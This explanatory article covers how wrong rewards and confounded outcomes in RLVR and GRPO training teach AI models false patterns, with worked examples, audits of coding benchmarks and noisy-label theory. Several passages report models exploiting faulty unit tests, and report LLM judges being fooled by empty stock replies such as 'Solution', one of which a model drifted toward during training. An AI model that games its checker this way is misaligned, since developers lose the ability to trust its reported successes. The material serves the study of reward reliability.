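# Noisy training data in self-improving AI systems: how wrong labels and confounded outcomes teach false patterns

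## What a self-improving system records and learns from

A self-improving AI system changes itself based on its own past attempts at tasks. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often set them up as agents, which can run code and edit files as well as write. In each round, the system attempts some tasks, an automatic procedure scores the attempts, and the scores determine which behaviour becomes more common. The method takes little human work to extend because nobody has to write a reference answer for every attempt, but the system learns from wrong scores in the same way as from correct ones.

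The basic unit of data is a pair consisting of a trace and a reward. The trace records the reasoning, actions, tool outputs, and final answer from a single attempt. The reward is a number attached to the trace, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The checker, which many papers call a verifier, assigns the reward. It may be a set of unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. It may also be a routine that compares the final answer with a reference answer, or a second language model acting as judge. A pair is clean if someone has checked the reward and found that it matches what the designer meant to reward.

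### One coding task through the loop

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 9, 7, the right output is 7. The checker consists of three unit tests, as many as each problem has in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP with deliberately corrupted rewards.

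The model writes four programs. The first removes duplicates, sorts the list and takes the second number from the top, which is correct. The second does the same without removing duplicates, so it returns 9 for the list above. The third returns the smallest number, and the fourth crashes. The checker runs all four and, if the tests are good, assigns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The system stores the four traces with their rewards. An update then changes the system so that its next programs look more like the first, which completes one turn of the self-improvement loop.

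Real training runs work the same way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek scored answers to competition programming problems by running them against predefined test cases. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model (2026) partly on larger tasks of this type, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The codebase's own tests supply the reward.

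A checker can reward a wrong attempt (a false positive) or fail to reward a right one (a false negative). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as the chance that a bad attempt gets reward 1, and the false-negative rate as the chance that a good attempt gets reward 0. When most attempts are wrong, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If 10 of 100 attempts at a hard task are right, a checker that accepts every right attempt and 10% of the wrong ones will reward 10 right attempts and 9 wrong ones. Nearly half of the attempts logged as successes are then failures.

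### Three kinds of update

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into its prompt, its accumulated memory and its parameters, or weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and edit the prompt and memory.

Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the traces that scored as successes. In the example, the first program enters the training set and the other three are discarded. The method goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started with a 6-billion-parameter model (GPT-J), a set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples. In each round, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer,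 then used the fine-tuned model for the next round. Questions the model got wrong provided no training signal, so the loop stalled once the model stopped solving new ones. To fix this, the researchers showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, reached 72.5%, compared with 36.6% for the same model with only worked examples in its prompt.

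STaR's filter checks only the final answer. A guess on a five-way question is right about 20% of the time however bad the reasoning, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that simple heuristics such as word similarity raise this to about 30%. They also considered sampling more varied attempts to collect more successes, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless. The researchers left open how to filter out bad reasoning, but filtered fine-tuning is still used. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1's training included a stage that selected the best of the model's own outputs and mixed them with other data, for about 800,000 samples in total.

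Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the failures too. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on openly released language models. Earlier systems typically trained a separate network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but a 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Many RLVR systems now restrict rewards to 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a way to make the checker harder to game.

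The third kind of update leaves the weights fixed. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe the basic arrangement, in which the agent adds the task, the trace and the outcome to an external store after each task, then retrieves relevant entries and places them in the model's input before the next one. Some agents keep only these raw records. Others condense them, and *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists several well-known designs, including Reflexion, which stores written reflections, and Voyager, which stores skills. After the coding task, such an agent might keep the note "remove duplicates before ranking". If the checker had passed the second program, the agent could just as easily have noted that it should sort the numbers and take the second from the top, and it would have carried that wrong lesson into later tasks. Some systems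 update both weights and memory, which *ENGRAM* (2026) treats as a separate category.

### What one wrong reward does to an RLVR update

RLVR needs an algorithm that converts rewards into changes in the weights. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same task, the checker scores them, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

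advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training adjusts their probabilities.

With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right program gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If the checker rewards the second program by mistake, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and every advantage in the group changes.

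| Program | Right? | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: removes duplicates | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2: keeps duplicates | no | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3: returns the smallest | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4: crashes | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Training now reinforces the faulty program exactly as strongly as the correct one, and the correct one loses about 42% of its push. (These figures divide by the number of attempts when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one fewer gives +1.5 and −0.5 for the clean group. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of convention among the things on which the estimate depends, but it leaves the signs as they are.)

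A false negative, by contrast, can prevent the model from learning from a correct program without teaching it a false pattern. If the checker rejects the only correct program, all four rewards are 0. Every reward then equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

The worst case for a false positive is a task on which every attempt fails. If one of four wrong programs is mistakenly rewarded, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and that program receives the full advantage of +1.73. The advantage grows with group size. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question, and a lone 1 in a group of that size has an advantage of about +7.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all attempts fail, or nearly all succeed, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. Each false positive therefore has the most influence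 on the hardest tasks, where few correct attempts compete with it.

### Four faults that need separate names

None of these updates checks whether the reward is correct. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that all methods to some extent "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function". The consequences depend on what is wrong with the pair, and the coding task can go wrong in at least four ways.

An unverified label may still be correct. Suppose a language model wrote the three unit tests and nobody ran them against a program known to be correct. Every reward in the log might be accurate, but nobody would know. Rad and colleagues observe that tests for harder coding problems are sparse and increasingly come from models. Plesner and colleagues checked that the reference solutions in their experiments passed all the tests, but they still caution that a finite test suite cannot establish that a program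 is correct on every input.

A random error is a wrong reward whose probability may depend on whether the attempt was correct, but not on the task or anything else about the attempt. For example, the machine that runs the tests may occasionally drop its connection and log a 0. A correct program that gets a 0 this way would most likely get a 1 if it were submitted again.

A systematic error recurs whenever an attempt or a task has a certain property. If none of the three tests contains a list whose largest number appears twice, the program that keeps duplicates passes every time, as does any other program with the same flaw, so repeating the tests will not expose the mistake. Systematic errors also produce false negatives. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a checker that compares answers as strings of characters and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the stored answer is (6 − e²)/6e², although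 the two are equal.

Confounded outcomes can teach a false pattern even when every reward is correct, so a more accurate checker would not help. Suppose the agent tends to submit its code without a trial run when the task is easy, and runs it several times first when the task is hard. Because easy tasks mostly succeed, skipping the trial run is correlated with reward 1 across the whole log, and a system that learns from this pattern will skip trial runs on hard tasks too. Task difficulty is the confounder because it influences both what the agent did and whether it succeeded. GRPO removes this particular confounder by comparing attempts at the same task, but it has a related weakness. In its basic form, it gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so a pointless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

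### Why a loop differs from training on a fixed dataset

In ordinary supervised training, the data is collected before the model learns from it. If 5% of the labels are wrong on the first pass, 5% are still wrong on the last, because nothing the model learns changes which examples it sees. In a self-improving loop, the model generates the examples, so an update can change how many of them are mislabelled. Suppose that one in ten of its programs for the second-largest-number task keeps duplicates, and that the tests pass all of them. If an update raises that share to one in five, the next batch will contain twice as many false positives, even though the tests and the checker's error rate on each type of program haven't changed. Rad and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics by letting both error rates vary over time, because the model and the checker's behaviour on its outputs may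 shift together.

Retraining from scratch does not break this connection. Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original GPT-J in every round to avoid overfitting, but the latest model wrote the training data for the next round. Any bad habit in its reasoning that still led to right answers therefore went into the next model's training set.

Developers accept that the training data depends on the current model because fresh data works better. *DeepSeekMath* compared filtered fine-tuning on samples from the initial model with filtered fine-tuning on samples from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, but the second later did clearly better as the current model's outputs grew less like the initial model's. Cursor trains its Composer model on fresh data from a live product. A full cycle takes about five hours, so the company can ship several new versions in a day and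 the training data stays close to what the current model produces. At that pace, a mistake in the reward can change the model's behaviour, and through it the next batch of data, before anyone has read many of the traces.

Regeneration also has an advantage over a fixed dataset, where a label that is wrong by chance stays wrong on every pass. A loop scores new attempts each time it returns to a task, so an accidental 0 from a dropped connection is unlikely to keep affecting the same kind of program. The missing test for duplicates, however, causes the same scoring error every time, and the share of attempts affected grows as the model learns to exploit it.

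## How wrong labels enter the training data, and how common they are

The missing test for duplicates is only one way a wrong reward gets into the log. A checker may compare attempts with a stored answer that is itself wrong, or fail to recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form. If the checker is a language model, it may accept a reply that contains no answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) gathered measurements of such errors from 58 studies. The error rates vary too much for any single figure to be typical, but the direction of the errors is more consistent. Rules that match answers err mostly by rejecting right attempts, while unit tests and judging models err mostly by accepting wrong ones. There are enough exceptions that a developer still has to measure each checker separately.

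### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct attempts and rewards any attempt that reproduces the mistake. Counting such errors takes a lot of work because someone has to solve the tasks again. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, and about 20% for PRM800K, a set of human judgements on the individual steps of maths solutions. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors.

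A reference can also be correct but incomplete, as when a question has two valid answers and the reference lists only one. The same survey describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately collected wrong labels by taking model answers that had been marked wrong. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually right and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

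### Answer matchers that reject equivalent forms

The best-known figure for answer matchers comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based maths checker rejected were right. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a common matching program that already allows for some differences in notation, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then re-examined the rejected answers, and the researchers counted the 87,000 that both models accepted as right. They checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

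The hand check covered only answers that both models had accepted, so it does not measure how many right answers the models missed. The true share may be somewhat higher.

The 38.5% is a share of the matcher's rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The other numbers allow a rough estimate of the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If the matcher correctly accepted all the answers it didn't reject, it wrongly rejected 87,000 of roughly 860,000 right answers, or about 10%. The real rate could be higher, because the count leaves out answers in the wrong format. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

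Most of the wrong rejections involved ordinary words in either the reference or the model's answer. Formatting was the next most common issue, followed by notation, such as an answer written as an interval when the reference used an inequality. For one source of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the errors during training on 5,000 hard questions, with eight attempts at each. About 20% of all attempts were right answers that the matcher rejected. Early on, the matcher marked all eight attempts wrong on 50% of the questions, while the language models did so on only 35%. A question whose attempts all score zero contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so the matcher's errors removed the training signal from about 15% of the questions.

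Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the matcher rejects. It raised one model's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% and added 6% overhead to training. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from answers that are hard to verify. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while accuracy on the other three changed by about a point in either direction. TinyV can only change a reward from zero to one, so any errors it adds are false positives. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often it makes them.

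How a developer configures a matcher matters as much as which one they choose. One audit in the survey rewrote reference answers in provably equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used matchers. The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the configurations. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Matchers do much worse outside mathematics. In another study, they recognised an average of 86–93% of right answers to maths problems, but only 35–58% of right answers to general science questions.

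### Unit tests that miss faults or reject valid programs

Researchers usually measure what a test suite misses by writing more tests. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. For MBPP, the collection behind the second-largest-number example, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. But only about half of the accepted programs that the researchers inspected were wrong, so the extended suite also had errors. Tests written by a language model can also be wrong. In one audit, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

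The most thorough audits are of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a description of a problem with the tests from the pull request (a proposed code change) that originally fixed it. The model receives the description and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds if every test passes after its change. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to filter out faulty ones.

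OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what that review had missed. The company had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests require specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a Python code analyser, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out. The tests for one task in the algebra library sympy cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one of them.

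The audit selected these 138 problems because they looked hard, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard, so they are not a random sample. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum because the audit did not examine the other 362, yet it is still well above the 5–10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*.

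OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. After software agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reviewed individual attempts instead of tasks and found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of them.

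Some tests in SWE-bench Pro let incomplete solutions pass, and others fail correct ones. The engineers judged the first fault to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A few tests expect the opposite of the correct result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in which an operator meaning "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and a list without a 3. The test expects false because it dates from before the project fixed the operator, so a correct program gets a 0.

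The number of false positives also depends on what the designer meant to reward. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had project maintainers review model-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Maintainers can reject working code for its style or structure, so a rejection does not always mean that the program was wrong. METR also assumed that the tests never fail a change that a maintainer would accept, which is hard to believe given OpenAI's audit.

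### From test sets to training tasks

Both benchmarks are used to evaluate models, so a faulty test distorts a published score without changing the model's weights. The faults matter for training because developers build training tasks from the same material. OpenAI attributes the faults to how that material was produced. People wrote the descriptions and pull requests for one another, often over long discussions, and wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, so a description and its tests don't necessarily form a self-contained task. Cursor's feature-deletion tasks could have the same problem because their reward also comes from a codebase's existing tests.

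There is some direct evidence that the tests in training sets also accept wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled and for at least 25.0% of those in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments for training agents. These figures give the share of tasks whose tests can be exploited, not the share of ordinary attempts that wrongly pass, because an attacker looking for flaws in the tests will find more of them than a model trying to solve the task. A training set without expert review could well be worse than SWE-bench Verified, which had three reviewers per problem.

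In training, a test that is too strict often has no effect, because every attempt scores 0. But if one attempt happens to use the name that the test requires, GRPO reinforces that attempt and makes equally correct ones less likely. A model can produce such a name from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes. On a task like that, the reward measures memory of the project more than programming skill.

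### Judging models that accept stock phrases

Developers use language models as judges when no rule can compare the answers. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and returns yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the reply with one of ten strings that answer nothing, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." Any yes was therefore a false positive. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning.

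Their results have been garbled in retelling. Cai and colleagues quote them as false-positive rates of 35–66.8% for judges such as GPT-4o when an answer starts with the step-by-step sentence. In the original, 35% is roughly the highest rate for GPT-4o on replies that consist only of punctuation. The 66.8% belongs to another judge, General-Verifier, which a different team had trained specifically to check answers, and the reply in that case was a blank space. The sentence was also the entire reply, not the opening of a longer one. The rates for the sentence itself cover a much wider range:

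| Judge | False positives on the step-by-step sentence, lowest to highest of five benchmarks | Highest rate for any of the ten strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3–53.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9–37.3% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1–47.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.7–90.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.8–86.6% | 95.1% |
| General-Verifier | 0.1–4.0% | 87.0% |

Testing a verifier with a single phrase is not enough. General-Verifier almost never accepted the step-by-step sentence, but on one benchmark it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time.

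These judges are more reliable on ordinary answers. On 500 ordinary replies, their agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B. A developer who checked only agreement would have approved both. Ordinary answers rarely consist of just the word "Solution", but a model can drift towards such replies during training. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when this happened in one of their own training runs.

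Error rates on ordinary maths answers are lower than the worst of these but still substantial. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. They also cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Several obvious remedies, such as using a larger judge, did not work reliably. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters resisted the strings better than those of 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the 7-billion model's average rate of accepting the strings on grade-school problems from 12.8% to 87.6%. Leaving the question out of the judge's input worked much better on those problems and cut the 72-billion model's rate from 87.6% to zero, but many non-mathematical answers make no sense without the question. The researchers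 also retrained two judges with 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten strings and agreed with human graders about as well as before.

### Why hard tasks give dirtier data

In the earlier example of 100 attempts, nearly half of the logged successes were failures because only 10 attempts were right. The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the true success rate on a task, FPR the false-positive rate, and TPR the true-positive rate, the share of right attempts that the checker accepts. A fraction p of the attempts is right, and the checker accepts TPR·p of them. It also accepts FPR(1 − p) wrong ones. So

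wrong share of accepted traces = FPR(1 − p) ÷ [FPR(1 − p) + TPR·p]

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 450 correct and 50 wrong attempts, so 10% of the accepted attempts are wrong. If only 5% are correct, it accepts 45 correct and 95 wrong attempts, so 68% of the accepted attempts are wrong.

| True success rate | Wrong share at FPR 10% | Wrong share at FPR 1% |
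|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 31% | 4% |
| 5% | 68% | 17% |
| 1% | 92% | 52% |

The true positive rate is 90% throughout. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the accepted traces, so on tasks with a 5% success rate and the weaker checker, about two thirds of the training examples would be failures. To reduce the share of failures to a tenth, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, which is lower than most of the rates above.

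Among rejected traces, by contrast, wrong rejections make up a larger share when the model usually succeeds. That helps to explain the TinyV figure. If the rough estimate above is right, the model was answering about 86% of the problems correctly, and at that level even a 10% false-negative rate makes nearly four in ten rejections wrong.

The formula treats the two error rates as fixed, but they can rise as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge working without reference answers rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. At a 5% success rate, lowering the TPR from 90% to 51% raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 68% to 79%.

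Developers still favour hard tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Xu and colleagues chose training questions that an 8-billion-parameter model got right at most 20% of the time. Selecting by low pass rate also gathers tasks that only look hard because their tests or reference answers are faulty, as happened with OpenAI's 138 problems. Some training methods drop any group of attempts that all receive the same reward, which removes tasks whose tests nothing can pass. This does not remove tasks that the model cannot solve but whose tests a wrong program occasionally passes. For those tasks p is zero, so every accepted trace is wrong.

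## Random label errors: slower learning, and the extra data needed to offset them

Random errors don't favour any particular wrong approach, so right attempts still receive more reward on average as long as the checker accepts them more often than wrong ones. But the errors shrink this difference in reward, so the system needs more attempts to detect it. The number of extra attempts depends mainly on Youden's J, which is the rate at which the checker accepts right attempts minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, but hard tasks can require far more attempts than J alone suggests.

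### The gap between right and wrong attempts

Under random error, a right attempt earns an average reward equal to the checker's true-positive rate (TPR), and a wrong attempt earns an average equal to its false-positive rate (FPR). With FNR for the false-negative rate, the difference is

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed this index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect checker has a J of 1, so errors shrink the expected gap between right and wrong attempts by the factor J. If a checker flips every reward with the same probability p, both error rates equal p and J = 1 − 2p. (In the previous section p was the success rate. From here on it is the flip rate.)

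The same factor applies when a system compares two strategies. A strategy that succeeds with probability s earns an average reward of FPR + J·s. The false-positive rate raises both averages equally, so the observed difference is J times the true one. Suppose one way of writing the ranking function succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. If the checker flips 30% of the rewards, J is 0.4 and the average rewards are 54% and 50%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 4.

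### Why the data cost grows as 1/J²

The random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so detecting a gap that is 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many attempts. In the example, the true 10-point difference is twice its standard error after about 200 attempts with each strategy. With 30% of the rewards flipped, reaching the same ratio takes about 1,250 attempts with each. In general, the number of attempts needed grows as 1/J².

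| Rewards flipped | J | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

The first few per cent of random error cost little, and the last few before 50% cost a great deal.

This rule holds when errors leave the variance of the rewards unchanged, which is roughly true when about half of the attempts succeed. On hard tasks, clean rewards are nearly all 0 and vary little, so even a modest rate of false positives adds a lot of variance. The amount of data needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/J² times the ratio of the noisy variance to the clean variance. The next table shows this factor for three checkers with a J of 0.7, for which 1/J² is about 2.

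| Checker | Cost at a 50% success rate | Cost at a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false negatives, no false positives | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 15% of each | 2.0 times | 6.5 times |
| 30% false positives, no false negatives | 1.9 times | 9.6 times |

On the harder task, where most attempts are wrong, false positives require about six times as much data as false negatives, even though J is the same.

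### The classical theory of noisy labels

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird derived the same factor for supervised learning in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Their learner chooses from a fixed list of rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If each label is flipped at random with probability p below one half, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 1/J².

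Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari extended the theory to unequal error rates in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) credits them with a simple noise-corrected version of any loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Work of this kind usually assumes, as *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) does, that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which is the same condition as J > 0. This ensures that the noisy labels still correlate with the true ones.

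However, more data doesn't help every learning method. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) called a method noise-tolerant if its classifiers are equally accurate on clean data whether they were trained on noisy or clean labels. Minimising the number of misclassified examples is strongly noise-tolerant. Minimising squared error is noise-tolerant only if every example has the same chance of a flipped label, and the other losses they analysed are not noise-tolerant. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* also cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that a common family of losses, combined with simple linear classifiers, performs close to random guessing even when the flips are symmetric. Whether random errors only slow RLVR down therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on J.

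### How the probability of a wrong answer changes under GRPO

Rad and colleagues worked this out for GRPO. They take one task and follow w, the probability that the model's attempt at it is wrong. (They write p for this quantity.)

GRPO's normalisation subtracts the same mean from right and wrong attempts and divides by the standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. The update then moves probability from wrong answers to right ones in proportion to this gap. It can do so only if the group contains both kinds, which contributes a factor of w(1 − w). The same factor enters again because a given change in the network's internal scores moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. The result is

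rate of change of w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ² = q(1 − q), with q the share of attempts that the checker rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J > 0, w falls towards 0 and the model learns the task.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero, and accuracy only drifts at random.
- If J < 0, w rises towards 1, and further training makes the model worse.

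Learning is fastest when the model gets the task right about half the time. If it never gets the task right, w stays at 1 even with a perfect checker, because there are no correct attempts to reinforce.

As long as J is positive, the error rates affect how fast the equation reaches its endpoint but not the endpoint itself. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that at a J of 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps. The 1/J² rule gives a fourfold increase in data because it accounts for sampling fluctuations, whereas the equation describes only the average update. Twice as many steps of the same size cover the same distance on average, but they also accumulate more random movement. To arrive just as reliably, training has to take smaller steps, and the total number of attempts then grows as 1/J².

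The type of error also affects how quickly the last wrong answers disappear. If the checker never rejects a right attempt, almost every reward is 1 late in training. The small σ then enlarges the push against the few remaining wrong answers, so w falls as 1/t², where t is training time. If the checker sometimes rejects right attempts, some rewards are always 0, σ stays well above zero, and w falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then means multiplying the training time by ten, instead of by about three.

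### A coding experiment with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct and flipped each attempt's reward independently at chosen rates. The model made eight attempts at each problem and went through the training set twice, which took 1,410 update steps. The accuracy figures come from 594 other problems and are averages over five runs.

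| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results clearly show the predicted change of direction at J = 0. At J = −0.1 the model lost nearly all of its ability, a much larger effect than J = 0.3 had in the other direction. The researchers suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0, and that this lowers the effective J further.

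Every noisy run finished with lower accuracy than the clean one. The noise may have slowed progress towards the same final accuracy, or it may have lowered the final accuracy itself, and the experiment provides little evidence to distinguish the two. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

They also treat the two runs with a J of 0.3 as support for their late-training result, but that result predicts that the run with only false negatives should have been slower, and it did better. Their equation does explain this when applied to the start of training. At the initial accuracy of 12.8%, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the push towards right answers is more than twice as strong with only false negatives. The model never got near the late stage, where false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

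### What "rate, not fate" assumes

The result holds in the limit of small update steps and freshly sampled attempts, and only without the penalty that many systems apply when a model drifts from its starting point. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in their experiment and analysed its effect separately. With the penalty on, training settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model ends up closer to its starting point, and random errors lower its final accuracy as well as slowing its learning.

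Another assumption is that J is positive on every task. The equation applies to each task separately, and J can be negative on some tasks even when its average is good. For example, if a task's reference answer is wrong, J is negative for any model that sometimes gives that answer. The equation then predicts that the model will get worse on that task, however accurate the checker is on other tasks.

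The noise must also be independent from one attempt to the next, which rules out systematic errors.

### Flipping test results on MBPP

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. The model attempted each problem 16 times. An attempt's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed, so each problem produced a 16 × 3 grid of results. They flipped some of these results in four patterns, drawing new flips each time the model returned to the problem. The table gives the scores for a 10% flip rate. A score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for answers without a code block. Before this training, the model scored 0.487.

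| What the researchers flipped together | Best score | Final score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 4 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.883 | 6 |
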